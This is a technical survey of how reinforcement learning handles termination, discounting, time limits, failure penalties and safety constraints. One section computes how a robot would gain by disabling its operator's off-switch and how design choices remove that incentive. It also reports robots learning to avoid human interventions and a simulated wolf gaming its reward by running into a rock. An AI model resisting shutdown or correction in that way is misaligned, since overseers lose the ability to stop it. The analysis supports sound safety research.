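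His alternative applies a concave function to the total utility of a life, so each additional unit of utility adds less than the one before. People then discount the future more than their mortality rate alone would justify. Because they might die young, they prefer to enjoy more early on, which would make a short life better.

For example, suppose a person gains one unit of utility per year and values a life with total utility L at 1 − e^(−aL). With a constant mortality rate μ, the person discounts at the rate μ + a. If μ is 1% and a is 2%, the rate is 3% a year, even though the person is impatient only because of the fear of an early death. An observer who saw behaviour under only one mortality pattern could not tell this person from someone with a 1% mortality rate and 2% plain impatience, but the two would react differently if mortality changed.

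### Hazards that depend on what the agent does

A fixed discount factor implies that termination is equally likely in every state and after every action. Dewanto and Gallagher list possible causes of termination, such as engine failure or someone shutting down a robot, and warn that a fixed γ may be inaccurate for causes that depend on the state or action.

Let h(x, a) be the hazard after action a in state x. The value of the action is then

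Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ(1 − h(x, a)) E[V(x′)]

where V is the value of acting as well as possible afterwards and x′ is the next state, given survival. The effective discount factor is γ(1 − h(x, a)), which varies with the agent's choices. Nanayakkara's method for intensive care uses this equation without a separate γ. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designer chooses the chance of continuing after each state and action.

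An agent that can influence its own termination has a reason to do so. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step, γ is 0.99, and an operator switches it off with probability 1% at each step. Its value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. If it could disable the switch, its value would be 100. The robot would therefore gain by spending up to 34 steps disabling the switch, even if it earned nothing and could still be switched off during that time.

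The designer could instead leave the operator out of the simulator and lower γ to 0.9801. A robot that ignores the switch still has a value of about 50, but disabling the switch no longer increases that value, because no action can change γ. Discounting and random termination are therefore equivalent for any policy that does not change the hazard, but they give the agent different incentives if it can change the hazard.

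Puterman and Chan note that a decision maker delays termination when rewards are mostly positive and tries to reach it sooner when they are mostly negative. If the robot lost 1 per step instead of earning 1, it would benefit from being switched off as soon as possible.

#### Counting a hazard twice

If a simulator already includes a real hazard, discounting adds another one. An agent with a 1% hazard per step and a discount factor of 0.99 has an effective continuation probability of 0.9801 per step. It plans as if it would last about 50 steps on average, when its true mean lifetime is 100 steps.

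This is appropriate if γ represents something else, such as interest or a risk that the simulator leaves out, but it is a mistake if the designer chose 0.99 to represent the same 1% hazard. If the simulator already includes every hazard that matters, the designer can set γ to 1, provided the total reward stays finite.

### A constant hazard of unknown size

If each run has a constant hazard but the agent doesn't know how large it is, surviving longer is evidence that the hazard is low. For example, suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 robots that look the same, but 500 are fragile, with a hazard of 10% per step, and 500 are sturdy, with a hazard of 1%. About 55 fail in the first step, so the average hazard is 5.5%. After 50 steps, about 3 fragile robots and 303 sturdy ones are left, and the average hazard has fallen to 1.1%. Each robot's hazard stays the same, but the average falls because a robot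 that is still working is probably sturdy.

The biologist Peter Sozou worked out the discounting that follows from this in 1998. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, apply his argument to reinforcement learning. Suppose the agent's uncertainty about the hazard rate λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over this distribution gives

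∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

The agent should multiply a reward at time t by 1/(1 + kt). This is hyperbolic discounting, and for distant rewards the weight falls much more slowly than under exponential discounting.

When the hazard rate is uncertain, its expected value falls as the agent survives. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, derive this expected value for gamma distributions over the rate, a family that includes the exponential. If the distribution is exponential with mean k, Bayes' rule gives an expected hazard rate of k/(1 + kt) after the agent has survived for time t. With k = 0.05, this is 5% per step at the start, 2.5% after 20 steps and 0.5% after 180.

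In the three-option example, crossing to C is still not the best choice when the hazard is unknown. The weight 1/(1 + kt) is an average of exponential weights, and B is better than C under each of them and therefore under their average. The same is true for any other distribution over constant hazards, as long as the hazard affects only the random deadline and not the refuges.

#### Preference reversals

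Hyperbolic discounting can explain why people's preference between two rewards may change when both are delayed by the same amount. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, a stranger offers someone $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million, since the stranger might not come back. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day.

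Hyperbolic discounting can produce both choices, but exponential discounting cannot, because one more day always multiplies the value by the same γ. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2 per day, waiting from today until tomorrow multiplies the value by 1/1.2, or 0.83, so the $1.1 million is worth only about $0.92 million. Waiting from day 365 to day 366 multiplies it by 74/74.2, or 0.997. If the stranger's promise has held for a year, it will probably hold for another day.

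"Reversal" can also mean that a person changes their mind as time passes. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, take an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April than an eight-hour one on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches, they want to put it off.

Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's model predicts the opposite. Each day that passes without the tax return going away, for example through Congress repealing the tax laws, is evidence that it will not go away later, so the person should be even more determined to do the shorter task. Similarly, someone who chose the $1.1 million and finds the offer still open on day 365 should be happy to wait one more day. They would switch to the $1 million only if they applied the original discount curve afresh and ignored the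 evidence of the past year.

Their own explanation is uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can wait by a raspberry bush or by a blackberry bush whose fruit is more nourishing but will probably ripen later. The blackberries are attractive partly because they might ripen early. As the days pass and they stay unripe, an early harvest becomes less likely. Losing that chance matters less for the raspberries, which are due soon anyway, so the bird eventually switches to them.

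#### Agents that discount hyperbolically

Standard learning methods rely on γ being the same at every step. Fedus and colleagues get around this by having one neural network learn values for many discount factors at once. A weighted sum of these values approximates the hyperbolic value, because

1/(1 + kt) = ∫ (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1) γ^t dγ

where the integral runs from γ = 0 to γ = 1.

They tested the method in Pathworld, a small environment where the agent makes a single choice between paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. There was no hazard during training, but each test episode had its own hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of the paths' values were almost exact, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor.

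A single γ of 0.975 selected the right path but gave the wrong values. For a path of 100 steps with a reward of 10, the true value is 10/(1 + 5), or 1.67, while this discount factor gives 0.80. The estimate is too low because most episodes that survive a long path have low hazards, which a single γ doesn't account for.

The hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on having roughly the right beliefs. Its error rose to 0.493 when it assumed twice the true value of k, and to 0.814 when it assumed half. When the true hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, its error was 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.266 of an agent with γ = 0.975.

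Fedus and colleagues also added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games, and it improved the results in 14 of 19 games. However, an agent that learned the same set of values but chose its actions using a single exponential discount did about equally well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning about several time scales at once, not from hyperbolic discounting. This is unsurprising because the games have no hidden hazard that varies from one episode to the next.

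Schultheis and colleagues note that this approach is limited because its policy does not change over time. This is harmless in Pathworld, where the agent makes only one choice. An agent that makes many choices should become more patient as it survives, so its policy has to depend on the time elapsed. Their method solves a dynamic programming equation in which the hazard rate is a function of time. Uncertainty about the hazard rate can also make the total reward infinite again. With weights of 1/(1 + kt), a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to infinity, because very low hazards are too likely. Schultheis and colleagues prove that, for bounded rewards, the total is finite if the gamma distribution's shape parameter is greater than 1. The exponential distribution does not meet this condition, because its shape parameter is exactly 1.

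### Time limits and true failures

Training usually runs in episodes with a maximum length, after which the simulator resets to a new state. An episode may end because the agent failed or because time ran out. If the learning algorithm treats both as failure, it adds a hazard that the real task does not have.

Many algorithms learn an estimate V of the value of each state. After a step from x to x′ with reward r, they move V(x) towards a target y that includes the current estimate for x′. Researchers call this bootstrapping. An algorithm that treats time limits as failures uses

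y = r if the episode ends for any reason

y = r + γV(x′) otherwise

For a task that continues after training, the correct target is

y = r if the agent fails

y = r + γV(x′) otherwise, including when time runs out

Suppose an agent never fails, earns 1 per step and cannot tell how much time is left. With γ = 0.99, its value should be 100. If training episodes last 200 steps and the algorithm treats their end as failure, one step in 200 appears to end in failure. The estimated value converges to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 67. With episodes of 50 steps, it is about 34.

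*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that this false hazard also depends on the agent's behaviour. The starting state appears to have a hazard of 1/T if the agent stays there for a whole episode of T steps, but no hazard if the agent always leaves at once. States that the agent tends to reach late in an episode look dangerous only because the time limit is near.

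#### When the limit is part of the task

In some tasks the deadline is part of the task itself, so it is correct to give no value to anything after it. As with the fixed horizons discussed earlier, the best action can depend on the time left, so the agent needs to observe that time. The value becomes V(x, n), where n is the number of steps left, and the target is r at the end of the episode and r + γV(x′, n − 1) before it.

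Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a car stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, the car has a 50% chance of moving forward if it stays in the queue. Overtaking raises that chance to 80% but carries a 10% chance of a fatal collision. An agent with a clock learned to choose between the two actions based on its position and the time left, while an agent without one could learn only a fixed mix of actions for each position.

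The time-limited and open-ended versions of a task can require different behaviour from the same robot. In a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot with a limit of 300 steps, the agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance, though it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. For the open-ended version, Pardo and colleagues corrected the target at the time limit. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

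The correction also helped in a task with no failures, in which a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually just enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent trained with the correction reached far more targets than the standard agent. In another experiment, an agent learned from a stored collection of past steps. Earlier researchers had found that learning slowed sharply when the collection was too large, but with the correction, the collection's size made almost no difference.

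#### Current practice

Software now makes the distinction explicit. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface for simulated environments, reports "termination" when the agent reaches a terminal state and "truncation" when the episode reaches its time limit. *rl-triton* (2026), a library that speeds up these calculations on graphics processors, sets the next state's value to zero after termination and uses an estimate of it after truncation.

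The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a true failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the most common error in calculating returns. It can remove an agent's incentive to survive. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step and the algorithm assigns the same value to a fallen robot as to an upright one. With γ = 0.99, every policy then has a value of 100, whether or not the robot falls. In *ReBound* (2026), a paper on fast driving, the standard target ends at a collision, so the value includes only rewards up to and including the first collision.

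Time limits can also be handled by extending episodes past the nominal limit, as *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does, until the missing rewards are too small to matter. If each reward has absolute value at most 1, the rewards after n extra steps have a discounted total of at most γ^n/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, this bound falls below 1 after 459 extra steps.

The same choice arises when a person interrupts the agent. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop a robot that was about to make a mistake. When the algorithm treated these stops as termination, the robot learned to avoid them even though the training added no reward or penalty for them. Avoiding them interfered with its task, and its success rate collapsed. The remedy was to treat each stop as truncation, so that the value of the next state still counted and the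 robot no longer lost its future rewards when it was stopped.

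## Penalties for failing and rewards for staying alive

When an episode ends at failure, the agent loses its later rewards, which discourages failure only if those rewards are positive. The designer can discourage failure more directly by adding a failure penalty p (a single reward of −p at the moment of failure) or an alive bonus (a positive reward for every step before it). In *Quadruped Locomotion on Non-Rigid Terrain using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a simulated four-legged robot receives a reward of −10 and starts again if its body sinks below 20 cm or pitches by more than 15 degrees, or if any part except a foot hits the ground.

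### One objective in two forms

With discounting and no time limit, the penalty and the bonus can be made equivalent. An agent that fails at step τ pays a discounted penalty of pγ^τ. An alive bonus of p(1 − γ) per step gives the same agent a total of

p(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)) = p − pγ^τ

This is p more than the agent gets under the penalty. The difference is the same on every run, including runs that never fail, so policies rank the same under both objectives, with or without a task reward. The quadruped's discount factor is 0.95, so its penalty of 10 is equivalent to a bonus of 0.5 per step.

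In the three-option example with γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10 for failing gives STAY an expected total of −4.97 and crossing to B −5.26. The equivalent bonus of 0.1 per step survived gives them 5.03 and 4.74. Both objectives rank the policies by their probability of surviving past a geometrically distributed deadline.

The equivalence does not hold if an episode can also end in success. Finishing the task stops the bonus but never triggers the penalty, so only the bonus gives the agent a reason to delay finishing. A reward of p on completion removes this incentive.

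### Without discounting

Suppose the task lasts at most T steps, rewards are not discounted, and the agent fails at step τ. If the agent receives a penalty p for failing before the deadline, its expected penalty is p(1 − S(T)), where S(T) is the probability of surviving all T steps. An agent that minimizes this penalty therefore maximizes its survival probability. If the agent instead receives a fixed bonus for each step it survives, it maximizes the mean of min(τ, T), the number of steps survived before the deadline.

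A penalty for failing and a bonus for each step survived can select different policies. Over 100 steps, the penalty selects crossing to B, which has the better chance of survival (42.6%, against 36.6% for STAY), while the bonus selects STAY, which gives more steps of survival on average (63.4, against 55.8). Crossing to B becomes better than STAY at a horizon of 70 steps under the penalty, but only at 178 under the bonus, because an early death loses the bonus for every remaining step.

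If there is no deadline and every policy eventually fails, the expected penalty is p for every policy, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The bonus for staying alive still ranks policies by their expected time to failure, if those times are finite in expectation.

| Setting | Failure penalty maximizes | Alive bonus maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, no time limit | Chance of outliving a geometric deadline | The same |
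| Undiscounted, T steps | S(T) | Mean of min(τ, T) |
| Undiscounted, no time limit, failure certain | Nothing, since all policies score −p | Expected time to failure |

A discount factor just below 1 restores the ranking but leaves the scores close together. With γ = 0.9999 and p = 10, the expected penalty is 9.86 for crossing to B and 9.90 for STAY. The designer can prevent the gap from vanishing as γ approaches 1 by raising p in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which keeps the equivalent bonus constant.

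### The price of risk

Most agents also have a task to do. Let J be a policy's expected task reward and F its expected discounted failure, E[γ^τ]. (In an undiscounted task of T steps, F is the probability of failing by step T.) The agent then maximizes

J − pF

Apart from a constant, this is the Lagrangian for maximizing J while keeping F below a limit. The penalty p sets how much task reward the agent will give up to reduce its risk of failure. With p = 1,000 in an undiscounted task, the agent will give up as much as 10 units of reward to reduce its probability of failure by one percentage point.

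Raising the price never leads to more failure. Suppose policy 1 is best at a price p₁ and policy 2 is best at a higher price p₂. Then

J₁ − p₁F₁ ≥ J₂ − p₁F₂

J₂ − p₂F₂ ≥ J₁ − p₂F₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (p₂ − p₁)(F₁ − F₂) ≥ 0, so F₂ is at most F₁. The first inequality then shows that J₂ is at most J₁. A larger penalty therefore trades task reward for less failure.

Consider a delivery robot with four routes:

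| Route | Task reward | Probability of failure | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 100 | 20% | below 67 |
| Side street | 90 | 5% | 67 to 750 |
| Park | 70 | 3% | never |
| Long detour | 60 | 1% | above 750 |

If the designer wants a failure probability of at most 3%, the park is the best single route, but no penalty makes it the optimal choice. Tossing a coin to choose between the side street and the detour also fails 3% of the time and earns 75 on average.

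A designer who picks p by trial and error may set a trade-off between failure and reward that nobody would accept if it were stated openly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated the trade-offs implied by nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared three outcomes: completing a trip, crashing halfway and staying parked. Seven of the nine functions score crashing halfway above staying parked.

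They also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a completed 10 km trip scores 100, a crash halfway scores −400 and staying parked scores 0. The car breaks even if it crashes once for every four completed trips, or once every 45 km. By this measure, none of the nine functions requires a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The most cautious one would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such drivers. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

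Realistic penalties are very large. In the 10 km example, requiring a million kilometres per crash would mean scoring a crash at about −10 million.

### When a finite penalty prevents failure

In a system without noise, a large enough penalty can prevent failure altogether. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves this using the "viability kernel", the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A car heading toward a wall leaves the kernel when it gets too close to stop, even though it hasn't hit the wall yet.

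The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The system is deterministic and the task rewards are bounded.
- The penalized problem has an optimal controller.
- Outside the kernel, failure follows within some fixed time T_f, whatever the controller does.

Under these assumptions there is a finite threshold p* such that, for every penalty p above it, every optimal controller keeps a system that starts in the kernel from ever failing and earns as much task reward as any controller that never fails. Raising the penalty further does not change which controllers are optimal in the kernel, because they never incur it.

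The proof compares the values of states inside and outside the kernel. Outside the kernel, the agent incurs the penalty within T_f steps, so the discounted penalty is at least pγ^(T_f). Raising p therefore lowers the values of these states without limit. Inside the kernel, the agent can avoid failure forever, and the value of doing so does not depend on p. Once p is large enough, leaving the kernel is always worse than staying.

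Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simpler formula. Suppose task rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and failure follows at most H steps after an unsafe action. An agent that takes the unsafe action gets at most

r_max(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) − pγ^H

An agent that stays safe gets at least r_min/(1 − γ). Staying safe is therefore better whenever

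p > [(r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max]/(1 − γ)

Thomas and colleagues penalize every step after failure, whereas this version applies a single equivalent penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 11 if failure takes at most 10 steps and 173 if it can take 100. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 100 steps, it is about 376,000, because discounting reduces such a distant penalty to almost nothing.

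#### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a robot that drives along a shelf. The task reward is −1 per unit of time until the robot reaches the far end, where the reward is zero. The reward is badly designed because the robot also receives +1 per unit of time while falling. It receives the penalty when it hits the ground.

Suppose the robot stands at the edge, the drive to the far end takes 5 units of time, a fall takes 1, and discounting multiplies rewards by e^(−t). Driving to the far end is worth −(1 − e^(−5)), or −0.993. Falling is worth (1 − e^(−1)) − pe^(−1), or 0.632 − 0.368p. The robot stays on the shelf if

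0.632 − 0.368p < −0.993

which means p > 4.42. If a fall took 5 units of time instead of 1, the threshold would be about 295. If the episode instead ended as soon as the robot left the shelf, with the penalty charged there, the threshold would drop to 0.993. It therefore pays to penalize the earliest state from which failure is certain, if the designer can identify it.

The task reward also affects the threshold. In a second example, a satellite must stay within a range of distances from a planet. If the only task reward is for reaching the desired orbit at rest, any positive penalty for failure is enough. If the satellite is rewarded for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty must be about 111, because the satellite can collect that reward on the way to a crash. If the task subtracts reward for high speeds and fuel use, the penalty must be about 136, because a satellite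 that can still recover loses reward by doing so.

Assuming a fixed T_f excludes many smooth models in continuous time. For example, suppose a system drifts away from a balance point at a speed equal to its distance x from that point, and fails at x = 1. Suppose also that its controls are too weak to reverse the drift near the edge of its viability kernel. The closer the system starts to that edge, the longer it can take to fail, with no upper limit. The discounted penalty can then be arbitrarily small, so no finite p is guaranteed to be enough.

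### When every policy can fail

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the viability kernel to noisy systems by defining it as the set of states from which some policy avoids failure with probability 1. If noise can cause failure under every policy, this set is empty and no penalty can produce a safe policy.

A large enough penalty p can still make the agent choose the least dangerous policy. With finitely many states and actions, only finitely many policies use one fixed action per state, and at least one of them is optimal for any p. Let δ be the difference between the lowest F among them and the next lowest, and let G be the largest difference in task reward J between any two of them. If p exceeds G/δ, no gain in task reward can make up for a higher F, so the agent picks the policy with the most task reward among those with the lowest F. Because F is discounted, minimizing it maximizes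 the chance of outliving a geometric deadline. This differs from minimizing the chance of ever failing, which may be 1 under every policy.

With infinitely many policies, δ can be zero. Suppose a robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, receives a reward of v, and fails with probability v². If the penalty for failing is p, the robot maximizes v − pv², so its best speed is 1/(2p) when p is at least ½. Raising p above ½ slows the robot down, but no finite penalty makes it stop.

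For tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a sufficient penalty in terms of two properties of the environment. The "diameter" is the longest expected time to reach an end state. The "controllability" is, roughly, the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. An optimal policy minimizes the probability of failure if the penalty is larger than any ordinary step cost and also exceeds

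(largest reward − smallest reward) × diameter / controllability

This has the same form as G/δ. As noise reduces the effect of the agent's choices, controllability approaches zero and the sufficient penalty grows without limit.

If the penalty for failing is infinite, every policy that can fail has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot rank those policies. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, give the example of climbing Everest, where every plan carries some risk of death. They state that above some finite penalty, the optimal policies are those with the highest probability of reaching the goal. In a small example, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty p for failing, the expected costs are 1 + p/2 and 3, so the agent picks the safe action once p exceeds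 4.

Their theorem also states that, among policies equally likely to succeed, the penalized objective selects the one with the lowest cost on successful runs. This does not hold in general, because the objective also counts the cost of failed runs. On the planning problems they tested, a penalty of 500 was large enough, and solving the penalized problem was at least ten times faster than maximizing the probability of success first and minimizing cost second.

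Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to noisy systems in which a controller can keep some set of states safe against every possible disturbance. If no such set exists, they suggest limiting the probability of failure instead of penalizing failure, which they expect "actually harms" the controller's performance. For example, if the delivery robot's designer would accept a 5% risk, a penalty of 1,000 makes the robot take the long detour and lose a third of the available reward.

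A penalty also cannot always enforce a limit on risk. As in the earlier fuel example, meeting the limit exactly may require choosing randomly between two policies, and the penalty that allows this makes both equally good. Massiani and colleagues point out that an agent trained with that penalty may then fail more often than the limit allows, or be needlessly cautious.

### When it pays to fail early

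Step costs encourage an agent to finish quickly, but failure also stops them. Suppose each step costs 1 and γ = 0.99. An agent that never fails pays a discounted total of 100. One that fails at step τ pays

100(1 − γ^τ) + pγ^τ

which is less than 100 whenever p is below 100. The best policy is then to fail as soon as possible. The equivalence explains this result, since a penalty of 100 has the same effect as a bonus of 1 per step, which exactly cancels the step cost.

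The same arithmetic applies to any constant added to the reward. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends, but in a task that ends at failure it has the same effect as lowering p by 1/(1 − γ). *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that negative rewards also make idealized general agents seek termination.

In a well-known case from a Chinese game, a simulated wolf hunted sheep. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 for hitting a rock and 0.1 for every second. During its initial training of 20,000 iterations, it learned to run into a rock, which lost it fewer points than an unsuccessful chase.

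One of the designers blamed too little training, and the wolf did eventually learn to catch sheep. The scores support this explanation. The wolf loses 2 points during a 20-second chase, so chasing scores better on average than hitting a rock immediately if the wolf has more than a 10% chance of catching a sheep. Dying early was better only for a wolf that hunted badly, but a wolf that dies early gets little practice at hunting.

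Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe a case in which the optimal policy is unsafe, so more training would not help. Each step carries a penalty of 1, the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for an ordinary step, the optimal policy goes straight there. Without noise, that penalty has to exceed 2 for the optimal policy to avoid the unsafe state.

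#### Imitation learning

In imitation learning, the reward itself is learned, so its sign may come from the algorithm rather than the task. GAIL, a widely used method, trains a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's and rewards the agent when the network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared versions of this reward in small grid worlds. In every environment, agents given always-positive rewards stayed until the time limit and failed to learn the task. Always-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In environments with other endings, they led to shorter episodes but fewer successes, because the agent often ended the episode without completing the task. A reward that could take either sign avoided this problem.

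*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes a pair of tasks for detecting this bias. In both tasks, the agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode early. Every true reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well on the second task and badly on the first.

#### Leaving the penalty until later

Discounting also makes postponing a penalty attractive. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot earned its main reward for being at a target at the end of an episode and received penalties along the way, which were larger while it walked. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run. If the reward covered too short a period at the end, the robot behaved much like Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot, jumping or leaning towards the target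 just before time ran out, which would make a real robot crash.

### The practical cost of large penalties

In a deterministic system, a penalty can in theory be far above the threshold without doing harm, but in training it can stop the agent from learning the task. An agent that has not yet learned to drive will crash on most attempts, so a large crash penalty teaches it to stay parked. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes the same problem in legged robots, which tend to stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling.

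Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, or starting from a policy that already drives well. A common remedy for legged robots is an extra reward for reaching a goal position. *Light-Loco-Parkour* could not use one because the robot does not track its own position. Its training includes a signal for each foot that grows from zero at the centre of a stone to one near the edge, so the robot gets information about risky steps before it falls.

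Large penalties also make the results of training runs noisier. If p is 10,000 and a policy fails in one run out of 1,000, the penalty per run has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 316. Estimating the mean to within a standard error of 1 takes about 100,000 runs, so a small improvement in task reward is almost impossible to detect.

Thomas and colleagues found that larger penalties reduced failures during training but slowed progress on the task. In a grid world where an agent has to walk around lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties also slowed learning, while small ones led to unsafe policies.

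Their remedy is to let the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. The algorithm tracks the highest and lowest values that the agent has predicted for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. In a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the episode, the agent failed far less often than agents trained with a standard method or with two methods that limited expected costs, but it also earned less reward. The estimate treats controllability as 1, its value in a deterministic task, so it may be too small when there is noise. Massiani and colleagues note that augmented Lagrangian methods, a standard tool of constrained optimization, also adjust the penalty repeatedly, which keeps it small but large enough to work.

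Thomas and colleagues reduce real failures by having the agent learn a model of its environment and practise in it. The algorithm simulates 10 steps ahead from states the agent has actually visited and applies the penalty to simulated failures. They removed the usual alive bonus from three of their four robot tasks because it would already have rewarded safety. Their method earned at least as much reward as several safe-learning methods that don't use a model, with far fewer failures.

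The theorem of Massiani and colleagues relies on the penalty lowering values outside the viability kernel without affecting those inside. A neural network usually changes its estimates for similar states together, so a large penalty can also lower the values of safe states near the boundary. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in this case.

The other problem is that an agent stops collecting data about a dangerous state once it has learned to avoid it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning’s Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, observed that agents then forget the danger and periodically return to it, even in very simple problems. They trained a separate network to predict the probability of reaching a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, and subtracted a multiple of this probability from the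 agent's learning targets. This penalizes the agent for approaching danger even if it has not failed recently.

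## Violations counted as costs or treated as terminations

Not every violation ends an episode. A legged robot can exceed a motor's torque limit or put a foot down too hard and keep walking, although frequent violations will eventually damage it. The failure time τ describes such events poorly, because one episode can contain many violations of different sizes. A designer can add them up and limit the total, or treat each one as ending the episode with some probability.

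The first option is a cumulative-cost constraint. Each step has a cost c, which is zero without a violation and grows with the size of the violation. The designer looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies

E[Σ γ^t c(x_t, a_t)] ≤ d

where d is the budget. This suits quantities such as fuel or exposure to radiation, where only the total matters.

### Losing a share of the future

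The second option assigns a continuation probability α to each state and action. At each step, the agent continues to collect reward with probability α. Otherwise it gets no reward for that step or any later one, though it keeps acting.

The agent receives the reward at step t only if every toss up to then has gone its way, so its expected total is

E[Σ γ^t α_0 α_1 … α_t r_t]

where α_t is the continuation probability at step t. The learning algorithm can use these averages without tossing any coins. The value of an action becomes

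Q(x, a) = αr + γα E[V(x′)]

This is the usual equation with αr in place of the reward r and γα in place of the discount factor γ. Factoring out α gives α(r + γE[V(x′)]), so a violation removes a share 1 − α of everything the agent could still earn. A robot that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99 can expect a discounted total of 100, and a single violation with α = 0.9 reduces that total by 10. If the robot violates the limit at every step, its value falls to 0.9/(1 − 0.891), or about 8.3.

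As with failure, the loss of future reward deters violations only if that reward is positive.

### Equal costs, different survival

A common choice is α = e^(−cost). The probabilities multiply along a run, so a run with total cost G survives with probability e^(−G).

Policies with the same mean cost can have different survival probabilities. For example, one policy might always accumulate a cost of 1, while another accumulates 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. Both have a mean cost of 1, so either both satisfy a constraint on expected cumulative cost or both violate it. If violations are instead treated as terminations, so that a run with cost C survives with probability e^(−C), the first policy survives with probability e^(−1), or about 0.37, and the second with probability 0.9 + 0.1e^(−10), or about 0.90.

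The survival criterion therefore favours violations concentrated in a few runs, whereas a budget counts each unit of cost the same. The first unit reduces a run's survival probability from 1 to 0.37, while the tenth reduces it from 0.00012 to 0.00005.

This also affects individual decisions, because an agent that expects little future reward has little to lose. Suppose an action earns an extra reward of 1 at a cost of 1, and the agent expects a further reward of V. Ignoring discounting, the action is worthwhile if e^(−1)(1 + V) > V, or V < 0.58. An agent with V = 100 refuses. If unavoidable violations with a total cost of 6 lie ahead, V falls to 100e^(−6), or about 0.25, and the agent accepts. Past violations don't change the decision, because they scale down the value of every option equally.

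A designer who worries most about rare runs with very large violations would want the opposite ranking of the two policies.

### Stopping when the budget is spent

An older idea is to end the episode when the constraint is violated. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) add up the costs during each episode and stop it once the total exceeds the budget. They prove that if the reward after stopping is low enough, the best policy for the early-terminated problem also solves the original constrained problem.

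They state the result for deterministic systems, where a policy that makes no random choices has the same total cost on every run, so limiting the expected total is the same as limiting the total of each run. With noise, the two limits differ. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives small examples in which runs end when they exceed the budget. In these examples, an algorithm that limits only the expected cost settles on the wrong policy, and the best action can depend on how much of the budget is left.

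With a budget of 1, the two policies from the earlier example rank differently under each rule:

| Measure | Always costs 1 | Costs 0 (90%) or 10 (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of staying within a budget of 1 | 100% | 90% |
| Survival with α = e^(−cost) | 37% | 90% |

Stopping at the first violation can also reduce the exploration needed during learning, because the agent never has to explore the violating states if they are absorbing. Sun and colleagues derive a bound on the reward lost during learning in deterministic problems with finitely many states. If 500 of 1,000 states are violations, stopping early can halve this loss in the worst case.

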